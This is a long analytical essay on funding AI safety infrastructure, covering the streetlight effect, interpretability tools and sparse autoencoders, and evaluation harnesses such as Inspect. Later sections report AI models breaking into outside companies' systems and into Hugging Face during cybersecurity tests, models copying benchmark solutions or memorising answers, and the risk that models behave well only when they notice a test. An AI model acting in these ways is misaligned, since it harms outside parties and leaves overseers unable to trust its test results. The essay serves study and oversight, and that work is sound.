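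Hoelzemann and colleagues studied 5,519 diseases and found that those whose best genetic lead in 2000 was middling were 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than those with only weak leads. The paper's abstract gives the difference as 16 points. Some of these diseases might have had no better gene to find, so the researchers looked for something that led scientists to study certain genes early, regardless of how promising they were. Human genes that also exist in laboratory mice are easier to study, and they appear in publications 2.6 years earlier than other genes. Diseases for which more of these genes happened to be middling leads had fewer and later breakthroughs.

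This result is especially relevant to infrastructure because it suggests that the tools scientists have can determine where they look first. But the database's ratings take into account how many sources support a gene's link to the disease, so a gene can get a high rating partly because many people studied it. The study is also a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed.

### When openness widens research and when it narrows it

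The two groups of studies are compatible because they examine different kinds of openness. The mouse agreements and the Landsat price cut made it cheaper to study many different questions, whereas early gene data made one answer look promising. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend "floodlights", data that cover the whole area of search, and cite Landsat and the Human Genome Project as examples.

A general tool can still narrow a field if it works well for only part of that field. The mouse study would probably not detect this, because it counts authors and keywords as new when they are new to a particular mouse. If ten groups gave up ten different methods and all adopted the same mouse, that mouse's citations would look more diverse even as the field became less diverse. The Landsat evidence is more convincing here because the newcomers studied places that had received little attention from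 anyone.

The streetlight effect also depends on rivalry between researchers. It relies on followers getting nearly as much credit as pioneers, and Hoelzemann and colleagues cite evidence that scientists who come second to a finding get about 79% as many citations as those who come first. When followers get less, exploring becomes more attractive. In the gem experiment, the effect disappeared when only one person could profit from each mountain. In genetics, a middling lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 17 percentage points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest scientists, but had no significant effect in the most crowded quarter.

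Streetlights do the most damage when breakthroughs are neither common nor extremely rare, because searching for one is then worthwhile for the field but not worth the risk for any one researcher. If breakthroughs are common, people explore for their own benefit, and if they are extremely rare, the group loses little by settling for a decent project.

### How far the results carry over to AI safety

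AI models and the tools built for them can go out of date within months. The effect of the mouse agreements was about twice as large after the five-year mark as in the period just before it. A tool that works only with this year's models won't last that long. But AI researchers publish faster than biologists, so some of the benefit should arrive sooner.

Another difference is that AI safety infrastructure is often easier to replace. A biologist without a Cre-lox mouse faced 18 months of work to make one, whereas a safety researcher without a particular library can often write the necessary code in days or weeks, or faster with AI coding tools. The counterfactual effect of a simple library may therefore be small even if everyone uses it, though large, well-tested libraries are harder to replace.

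Access to a closed model is a better parallel to the mice, because the company that owns the model sets the terms and researchers can't program their way around them. But owners differ in what they allow, and the contrast between Cre-lox and Onco mice suggests that a funder should first find out which restriction is stopping people. For example, more API credit does nothing for researchers who need to see a model's activations, and published weights do little for those who need only text output and can't afford to run the model.

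AI safety may be unusually prone to the streetlight effect, because it is a small field whose researchers share results freely. A published set of sparse autoencoders for one model makes that model much easier to study than others, and fairly promising early results could keep researchers working on it. Newcomers might not correct this as they did with Landsat, because few of them will have a personal tie to a neglected agenda.

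These studies measure whether more people publish more papers on more topics. That is a reasonable goal for science policy, but it doesn't necessarily make AI safer. I expect a safety funder would learn more from asking experts to judge a sample of the work than from refining the paper count.

Funders of AI safety infrastructure could measure its counterfactual effect themselves, although in small programs they could detect only large effects. Suppose a computing program has 100 suitable applicants and draws lots for 60 places. If 50% of the winners and 40% of the losers go on to produce useful work, chance alone could easily explain the ten-point difference. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would take nearly 800 applicants, but 100 would probably be enough to detect a 30-point difference.

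A funder can't assign access to an open-source library by lottery, but the library's maintainers could randomly choose which of several similar models to support first. Comparing later work on the models supported early and those supported late would be much like comparing the two groups of mice. With either method, the funder should also ask researchers who lacked access what they did instead, since some will have done the same work with another tool.

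## How neutral interpretability tools are

In 2025, some leading interpretability researchers lost confidence in sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method their field had spent heavily on. This is a rare but partial test of the second premise in the case for infrastructure, that a tool stays useful when the favoured approach disappoints. The test is partial because one method lost favour while interpretability research as a whole continued.

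How useful each tool remained depended on how far its design assumed a particular method. Interpretability tools come in three layers. Activation libraries let researchers read and change a model's activations. Platforms display results and let people share them. Trained components, such as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), are already fitted to a particular model, and each kind is specific to one method.

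### Code for reading and changing activations

TransformerLens, created by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, is an activation library. Ordinary software for running a language model returns the output and discards the activations that each layer computed. TransformerLens adds hook points, fixed places in the computation where researchers can attach their own functions. At each hook point, the library passes the activations to the attached function, which can save them or return different ones for the next layer to use. Saving the activations at every hook point produces a cache, a full record of one run.

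Patching combines the two abilities to find where a model holds a piece of information. Suppose a model correctly completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researcher also runs it on the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, gets "Sacramento" and caches the activations. They then rerun the Dallas sentence, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one word with those from the Oakland run. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the overwritten activations held information that the answer depends on. Repeating this for every layer and word shows where the information travels.

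Patching doesn't require a theory of how models represent ideas. A researcher can use the same hook points to train an SAE, steer a model or test a rival method. However, early versions of TransformerLens were much less neutral about which models people could study. Larson (2026), now the primary maintainer, explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that versions 1 and 2 contained their own implementation of a transformer, the standard design for language models, and contributors had to map every new architecture onto it. Interpretability code written for one model then worked on the others, but each new architecture took a lot of effort, and any difference between the TransformerLens version and the original model could hide a bug. Support for new models fell behind the field.

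In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer writes that missing models were among the most common complaints an earlier maintainer heard from users. Many people didn't know how to add a model, and it was hard to make sure that the library gave the same outputs as the version on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models. Meyer considered several remedies, including a general wrapper around the Hugging Face model, but he thought it very likely that none of them would turn out to be the solution.

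Version 3.0, released in April 2026, does roughly that. It runs the original Hugging Face implementation, and an adapter matches the model's parts to a small set of standard components with hook points in the same places. One adapter covers every model with the same architecture. Larson counts 48 architectures and 9,000 models, compared with about two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out. Automatic tests compare each adapter's outputs with the original model's, and a public table lists the models the maintainers have verified end to end. Version 3.0 also no longer rearranges a model's weights by default.

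Some of the bias towards convenient models remains. At launch, the new system lacked the old option for spreading a model over several chips, which very large models need. Its support for designs other than the transformer was a rough first attempt. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft new adapters, which could shorten the wait for new models to be supported.

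TransformerLens has served competing methods. The gallery in its documentation lists eight research projects that used it. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* explains how a small network suddenly learns to generalise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* automates the search for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour. The "tuned lens" project reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers.

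All eight projects are interpretability research, though, so the gallery is no evidence that the library has served other agendas. The gallery is also old and incomplete. Control researchers could use an activation library to build monitors for signs of harmful intent, but evaluators who only read a model's answers don't need such a library.

Other groups have built their own activation libraries, which makes any single one easier to replace. Google DeepMind uses a tool called Mishax, and the team behind the National Deep Inference Fabric wrote NNsight. In August 2026 the platform Neuronpedia released interp-engine, which its developers built from scratch with AI assistance. According to Lin's *Introducing* (2026), it has 34 standard hook points and runs one large open-weight model more than 40 times as fast as Hugging Face's standard software. While checking it on more than 50 models, the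 developers found incorrect outputs in other libraries.

Duplicate libraries have some value because researchers can use each one to check the others. But the more libraries there are, the smaller the counterfactual effect of a grant to any one of them.

### A platform that outlived its first purpose

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as an online reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. Its founder, the former Apple engineer Johnny Lin, wanted the public to explain what each neuron responds to, so he turned the task into a role-playing game. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players wrote over 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one part of one research question, so in early 2024 the team closed it and rebuilt the site for researchers.

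The new site collected SAE dashboards. Each is a page about a single feature, with the passages that activate it most strongly, an automatically written label and a box for testing new text. When the team made the code open source in March 2025, the site had more than 60 million features from 11 models. Anyone can now run a private copy, which gives researchers some protection if the main site closes.

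Neuronpedia has since added other methods, beginning with circuit tracing, which Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made available as a library called circuit-tracer. The library draws a graph of some of the internal steps that led a model to its output. In Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025), the graph for the Dallas sentence runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Suppressing the Texas features made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York, and adding a California feature made it answer "Sacramento". Lin calls this pretty strong evidence for the graph, though not proof.

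In January 2026 Neuronpedia added the Assistant Axis, a way to monitor how far a model has drifted from its usual assistant persona. Researchers can also cap the activations to limit the drift. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that, in the demonstration on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the capped version is less prone to harmful or sycophantic replies.

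Natural language autoencoders arrived in May. Each is a pair of models. One describes a set of activations in plain English, and the other tries to recover the original activations from the description, which is scored on how well this works. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the descriptions can be wrong or invented. The Jacobian lens, which looks for concepts that a model could put into words but has not, followed in July. *Welcome to the J-Space* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) reports that it was available for 12 models.

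Neuronpedia mainly hosts SAE features, but its team also added AxBench, a Stanford test in which simple methods steered language models better than SAEs did. The team also built a way to search AxBench's "concepts", an alternative to SAE features.

The platform stayed useful because people kept rebuilding it. Lin wrote in 2025 that the team's engineering time limited collaborations, and that the database design had been changing significantly from week to week. If a funder had paid for the SAE dashboards and then stopped, the platform would have covered only SAEs.

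Neuronpedia also tends to follow the large laboratories. Of the nine releases featured on its home page, five come from Anthropic or its fellowship program and two from Google DeepMind. Individuals also contribute, but mostly SAEs for additional models. Following the leading laboratories protects users when those laboratories change direction, because the platform soon hosts their new work. It does much less for a method that no laboratory has taken up, which is a small-scale version of the amplification objection.

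### Components that embody one method

Researchers developed SAEs because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. SAEs are based on the idea that a model can detect millions of features but uses only a few of them at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) gives the example of a relativity feature, which should be active when a model answers a question about Einstein but not when it writes about omelettes.

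An SAE takes the activations at one place in a model, written as a list of numbers x, and converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = σ(Wx + b). The function σ sets weak values to zero. The SAE then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features as x̂ = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) measures how many features are active and λ sets the penalty for using them. A higher penalty gives a description with fewer features but a less accurate reconstruction. Nobody tells the SAE which features to look for, so researchers have to work out what each one means from the texts that activate it.

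An SAE fits only one place in one model, so covering a whole model takes many. For Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, on two sizes of its open-weight model Gemma 2. Training them took about 15% of the compute used to train the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and required storing 20 pebibytes of activations.

When Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2, Google DeepMind had to train new interpretability components. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the Gemma 2 project, and trained more than a trillion parameters. Few academic groups could have done either project, so publishing these components probably had a much larger counterfactual effect than publishing another activation library would have had.

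The release also includes transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but approximate a step of the model's computation. Circuit tracing requires them, and Anthropic's first graphs for Gemma used transcoders from the original Gemma Scope project.

Like a trained component, a library can be built around one method. SAELens, a library from Neuronpedia's parent organisation, Decode Research, trains and runs SAEs of many designs. It is therefore neutral between kinds of SAE, but it would lose most of its value if researchers gave up on SAEs. TransformerLens briefly contained SAE code, but Meyer removed it in version 2.0 and directed users to SAELens. As a result, later doubts about SAEs had little bearing on TransformerLens.

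Chanin and colleagues report that circuit-tracer now works with any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library once someone has written a simple mapping. But a new model still needs its own transcoders.

### Two tests of sparse autoencoders

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Two teams tested this with probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, trained on labelled examples to answer a yes-or-no question. An SAE probe uses a few SAE features instead of the raw activations. Researchers hoped SAE probes would work better on unfamiliar data because they would rely on meaningful concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training examples.

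Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained probes to recognise harmful requests to a Gemma 2 chatbot. Their 4,046 training examples included harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and requests that only looked harmful, such as one to count the words in a dangerous question. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training.

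The linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe based on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. Probes based on about 20 features fit them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had expected them to have an advantage.

One possible reason the SAEs did poorly was that Google DeepMind had not trained the originals on the model's own conversations. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the real activations, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded information about harmful intent.

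The other test was much broader. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared SAE probes with five standard methods, including logistic regression, a common way of training a linear probe. For a fair comparison, they imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on a validation set, then measured whether adding SAE probes to the choices improved the final results.

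On ordinary data, the imaginary practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and was slightly worse off on average. SAE probes did not help when examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but did not activate on the French translation.

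The choice of comparison mattered a great deal. Probes that used SAE features from only the last token (a word or part of a word) of each text beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. Letting the SAE probes use the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole text too. The team's post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative.

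The two studies are not independent. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both, and each study relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected both results. However, Kantamneni and colleagues replicated their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. They also compared eight SAE designs and found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement from the newer ones.

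Gemma Scope helped produce these negative results by letting Kantamneni's team test SAEs on over a hundred datasets without first training hundreds of SAEs. Funders benefit from finding out sooner that a method has been oversold, although a count of successful applications won't capture this.

### Google DeepMind's decision and the replies

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving lower priority to research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Smith and colleagues doubted that SAEs would transform interpretability and suspected that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not think SAEs were useless. Their own probing results would not have been enough on their own to change course, but they also cited known defects in SAEs and other teams' failures in steering models and removing dangerous knowledge.

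They still wanted to keep using SAEs to explore strange behaviour and debug data. For instance, they had learned from SAE features that harmful and harmless prompts in their datasets differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. However, Kantamneni's team found that simpler methods could detect similar flaws.

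Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argued in the comments on the post that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes, because there was never a strong reason to expect a classifier to generalise better by using only a few understandable concepts. A linear probe used purely as a classifier doesn't explain anything either, so he counted its better performance as evidence against interpretability in general. Another commenter pointed out that an SAE probe has no information that a linear probe lacks, and that a test with labelled examples is bound to favour a method designed to learn from labels over SAEs, which are meant to find things that nobody has labelled.

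A member of Google DeepMind's team replied that the size of the gap mattered, because SAEs should at least have come close if they had found the right concepts. The two sides largely agreed, though, that SAEs can group activations in useful ways but are unlikely to reveal a model's true set of concepts.

Marks saw most of the value of interpretability in correcting what a model relies on when no data can isolate the problem. He and his colleagues had earlier used SAE features to stop a classifier from using gender to guess people's professions, without any data that separated the two. Later research found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still believed in the approach.

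This dispute matters for the neutrality of activation libraries. If only SAEs have failed, researchers can use the same hook points for something else. But if Marks is right that simple methods often make interpretability unnecessary, the libraries lose some of their value too, though not all of it, because linear probes also need access to activations. Smith and colleagues expect linear probes to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Control researchers could value that even if they never learned what the activations meant.

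Nine months after lowering its priority for SAE research, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2. The two decisions are largely compatible, because a team can stop trying to perfect a tool and still publish it for those who find it useful. Gemma Scope 2 also differs from its predecessor in having many more transcoders for circuit tracing, tools aimed at chatbots, and a training technique called Matryoshka, which Smith and colleagues had identified as a promising improvement.

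In its announcement, Google DeepMind credits the original Gemma Scope with enabling research on hallucination, on uncovering information hidden in a model and on training safer models. These uses go beyond interpretability for its own sake, but the list comes from the company that released the tools and doesn't establish that SAEs beat simpler methods. Lin and Chanin also fed some SAE features into a natural language autoencoder, a newer technique, and sometimes got sensible labels for them, though they don't know why this works.

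The evidence on SAEs is mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs accounted for around 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. However, *Methodological disaster zone* (2026) mentions a reply to AxBench whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple methods at steering after all.

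### What survived the change of method

TransformerLens remained useful because researchers need activations for linear probes as much as for SAEs. Its more serious problem was falling behind new models, which version 3.0 addressed without favoring any method. Neuronpedia also remained useful, but only because its team did substantial new work to support each method it added.

Trained components are the least neutral layer. The SAEs in the first Gemma Scope lost value when the case for SAEs weakened, and lost more when researchers moved on to newer models. But they kept some value, and people are still making new SAEs. Neuronpedia now hosts SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, including a set from the Chinese company Alibaba. Newer methods also have trained components. The download page *jacobian lens*, for example, offers lenses already fitted to specific models, and these will lose value in the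 same way if researchers abandon the method or the models.

Activation libraries and Neuronpedia stayed useful when interpretability researchers changed methods, but this does not make interpretability tools neutral between agendas. All three layers would lose most of their value if activations proved uninformative about safety. Even the activation libraries are not a hedge against the failure of SAEs, because that failure did not make them more valuable.

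The layers also create a trade-off for a funder. The most neutral tools are the easiest for researchers to replace, while most groups couldn't train components on the scale of Gemma Scope themselves. Funding trained components therefore has a larger counterfactual effect, but it is a bet on a particular method, and the funder loses more if that method disappoints. The funder could limit the loss by first paying for components for a single model, letting outside teams compare them with linear probes and other simple methods, and extending them to more models only if they do something the simple methods can't. Existing tools can also make a method's weakness harder to notice. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that one practical advantage of SAEs was that Neuronpedia already provided the means to label their features. Researchers may therefore have kept choosing SAEs partly because the tools were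 there, which would be an example of the streetlight effect.

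## Evaluation software: shared standards and shared faults

Evaluation software can serve more agendas than interpretability tools, because most tests need only a model's text output. But when many teams run the same test through the same program, a mistake in either is a common fault that can give them all the same wrong answer.

### One test, from question to log

Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation harness, divides a test into a dataset of questions, a solver that gets answers from a model, and a scorer that grades them. Its documentation, *Inspect*, introduces these parts with a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether someone understands that others can hold false beliefs.

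Each row of the dataset contains a question and a target answer. In one row, Hannah and Noah are on a patio, where there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The question is where Hannah will look for it, and the target is "pantry". If the question were about Noah, the right answer would be "bucket".

The solver in this example adds an instruction to reason step by step, sends the prompt to the model, and then has the model criticise and revise its own answer. To find out whether the self-criticism helps, a researcher can delete that step and run the test again.

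The model may put "pantry" somewhere in a long paragraph, so the scorer uses an AI model to check whether the answer agrees with the target. Inspect then logs each question, answer and score. The researcher can change one setting to repeat the test on another company's model or on an open-weight model on their own machine.

Many safety tests require a model to do something rather than answer a question. In another of UK AISI's examples, the model has to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, on a computer system. The solver is an agent, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and receives the result. It has one tool for running commands and another for keeping a to-do list. The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from the researcher's files and other systems. The model gets three attempts, and the scorer checks whether its answer includes the flag.

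Inspect Evals is a companion collection of ready-made tests. Without it, a researcher who wants to run a test described in a paper has to get the original code working, and that code may be unmaintained. UK AISI launched the collection in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, a London organisation that managed it in 2025. It began with "dozens" of tests (Allaire, *Announcing Inspect Evals*), had more than 90 by September 2025, and has since passed 200.

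*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of the repository's maintainers, describes how contributors check new tests. They run leading models on the new version and look for results within 5% of the original ones. To save money, they often use a random subset of the questions, spending at most $100 or covering 10–20% of the data.

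A check like this can miss sizeable errors. Suppose the subset has 100 questions, the model gets about half of them right, and the tolerance is five percentage points. Chance alone will push the score outside that range about a third of the time, even if the new version is perfect. A version that is wrong by five points will pass nearly half the time. The maintainers also read logs by hand to check that a model or a person could complete the tasks, which can reveal errors that don't show up in the scores.

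UK AISI's Engineering Playbook covers the harness and the infrastructure around it, with open-source code for some parts. It divides the work into five layers, and a team can adopt one without the others. "Evaluate" is the testing framework, and "Isolate" matches the sandbox to the danger of the task. "Connect" manages and audits calls to model providers, "Run" gives researchers a place to work, and "Scale" covers hosting the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

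### Who uses Inspect, and for what

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, already had its own harness and had run tens of thousands of test samples on it. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would build all its new evaluations on Inspect. In Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, the main reasons are to avoid duplicating work and to share tests more easily, since moving tests into a partner's framework had been painful. Apollo also expected Inspect to add features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes. (UK AISI's later summary reads as if Inspect already had them.)

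This is good evidence that Inspect is useful, because Apollo had an alternative and knew how much work switching would take. It is weaker evidence of a counterfactual effect, since Apollo would have run evaluations anyway and mostly gained engineering time and easier collaboration.

METR has built its own open-source cloud platform on top of Inspect. UK AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the public one in Inspect Evals, according to a UK AISI staff member's testimonial that Arcadia Impact collected for a funding appeal. In the same appeal, a researcher on UK AISI's White Box Evaluation Team says Inspect Evals let the team test models on a much wider range of tasks and make stronger claims. If that is right, Inspect Evals improved research that the team would have done in some form without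 it.

A common harness also helps people compare models, because it can record how each model did on exactly the same questions. Suppose model A gets 280 of 400 questions right and model B gets 260, a difference of five percentage points. If an analyst uses only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B²) ≈ 3.3 points,

so the 95% confidence interval is about 5 ± 6.5. The difference could easily be chance. Now suppose the logs show that A alone was right on 40 questions and B alone on 20, while on the other 340 they were both right or both wrong. The analyst can score each question as +1, 0 or −1 and use the standard deviation of those scores:

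SD_d / √N ≈ 0.384 / √400 ≈ 1.9 points.

The interval shrinks to 5 ± 3.8, which excludes zero. Abbas and colleagues recommend this paired method, which requires nothing extra if both teams have kept compatible logs.

Inspect serves several agendas. Besides tests of coding and hacking ability, UK AISI's *Inspect Evals* includes tests of whether safeguards withstand attack and whether models contradict their own beliefs when pressed to lie. UK AISI also lists extensions such as Petri, Anthropic's framework for testing hypotheses about a model's alignment, and Control Arena, which runs AI control experiments. Researchers also modify existing tests to study evaluation awareness, or whether models notice they are being tested. *BenchMarker* (2026) uses Inspect to grade tests instead of models, looking for multiple-choice questions that are badly written, can be answered by a shortcut, or may have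 been in a model's training data.

Evaluation harnesses don't serve all safety research equally, though. Theoretical work that involves no model doesn't need one. Interpretability researchers can use one to run a model through many tasks, but they need other software to study its activations.

Evaluation awareness could also make several of these uses fail together. If models behave well only when they notice a test, tests of honesty, alignment and safeguards all become less reliable, however good the software is. The harness would still be useful for studying that problem. Control experiments are less affected, because researchers usually tell the model to attack and then check whether the safeguards hold.

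### What a common standard costs

Apollo knew that switching to Inspect meant giving up a harness that suited its needs more closely and that it could extend without waiting for anyone. It also disagreed with how strictly Inspect checks data types, one of the software's basic design choices. Moving its old tests would take weeks and introduce new bugs. Apollo accepted these drawbacks partly because the Inspect team answered complex questions within minutes or hours and built many features by the next morning, though a future team might be slower.

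In September 2025 the maintainers of Inspect Evals asked users for feedback. Six UK AISI staff and two CAISI staff sent detailed replies, which Arcadia Impact summarised in its appeal. Some tests crashed because of mistakes in them. Others failed silently, because a tool was set up badly or a model earned points without doing the task. An update to version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's software stopped some tests from working, and Arcadia Impact warned that such changes could also alter results without anyone noticing.

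Silent failures are more dangerous than crashes because they produce a believable number, so the user doesn't know anything went wrong. If a model fails a hacking test because its command tool was broken, the result looks just like evidence that the model can't hack. Some users had therefore stopped trusting the tests and were running their own checks, which used up part of the time a shared collection was supposed to save.

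Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could become a single point of failure, spread its errors through the field, and lead everyone to neglect abilities that its tests don't measure. They also note that standardisation might discourage people from inventing better tests.

### How a bad test spread

A test can be faulty even when the harness that runs it works correctly. SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a description of a real software problem and checks its solution with tests that the model can't see. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to remove faulty problems. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

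Eighteen months later, OpenAI withdrew its support. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

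By this count, about 82 of the 500 problems were flawed. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, which left about 96 unsolved, so flawed problems could account for most of the apparent room for improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It had apparently seen some of the answers in training, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. A model could therefore score higher because it remembered more answers, without being better at programming.

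OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead, but retracted the recommendation after finding that this benchmark was faulty too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Some hidden tests were too strict, while others were so weak that incomplete solutions passed, so nobody could correct a score simply by raising or lowering it.

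In the meantime, CAIS had used SWE-bench Pro to track AI progress on a public dashboard. To validate its setup, CAIS reproduced the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This was a sensible check of the software, but it couldn't reveal a fault in the benchmark itself, because both organisations used the same questions and hidden tests. Inspect Evals' comparison with original results has the same weakness, because a faithful copy of faulty code will pass.

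The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking service Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after independently discovering that some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

Such mistakes can affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses measures of coding ability in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. A test that wrongly rejects good solutions makes a model look less capable, and perhaps less dangerous, than it is.

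### One contractor, several companies

AI companies can also share a fault through a contractor. Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company, tests the hacking ability of new models for several developers. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had broken into an outside service's systems during an Irregular test (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three company systems in May, also during cybersecurity testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents.

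The companies shared a single test scenario. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the customers' disclosures to the same underlying issue in that scenario, which led to incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that people had mistaken one supplier's problem for four separate failures. Four companies independently losing control of their models would be much stronger evidence about the models than four companies using the same faulty test.

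The case partly supports the view that a shared fault needs fixing only once. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six involved in such incidents, according to Willison (2026). Irregular says it worked with one customer to contain the problem and fixed it before the first public disclosure on July 30. Every customer using the scenario benefited from that repair.

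But information about the fault spread much more slowly. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, yet the public did not hear about Google's case until seven weeks after the first disclosure. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that in early August Irregular would not say whether other clients had been affected. Anyone can read the list of repairs to an open-source harness, but outsiders depend on a private contractor and its customers to disclose a fault.

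Using more contractors would solve only part of the problem. A second supplier protects a developer from mistakes that only the first one makes, but every supplier faces the danger of giving capable models hacking tasks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed a separate incident in tests run by UK AISI, and the attack on Hugging Face did not involve Irregular either, as ComplexDiscovery points out.

### Dependence on Hugging Face

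Many evaluation and interpretability tools, including TransformerLens, rely on Hugging Face for models, and many evaluations also download their questions from the site. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released in November by Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains Inspect Evals, requires several Hugging Face packages. If Hugging Face became unavailable, five different tools supported by the same funder could all stop working on the same day.

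In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. The worst result of such an attack for users of shared tools would be a secret change to a popular dataset or package, which could spread to thousands of projects before anyone noticed.

Ownership is another concern. In September, Nvidia, the chipmaker that is also donating computing to British safety research, announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia says more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site, according to UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. In late October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry is not evidence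 of wrongdoing. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 and says Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies.

Researchers can limit their dependence fairly easily by keeping copies of the datasets and models they need, and by staying on a package version that works until they have tested the next one. Inspect Evals already lets users download data on one machine and copy it to another that has no network connection. Replacing Hugging Face as the place where developers publish new models would be harder, because thousands of people would have to agree to move.

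### When one repair is enough

The best reply to worries about shared faults is that separate tools have faults too, and fewer people look for them. Inspect's changelog has many small examples. In one, UK AISI fixed an error that had cut off some long answers from Google's Gemini models, which could have made Gemini look worse on any test that needed long answers. If each team had written its own software, some might never have found a similar mistake. OpenAI's audits are a larger example, because few users could have paid five or six engineers to review every suspicious problem.

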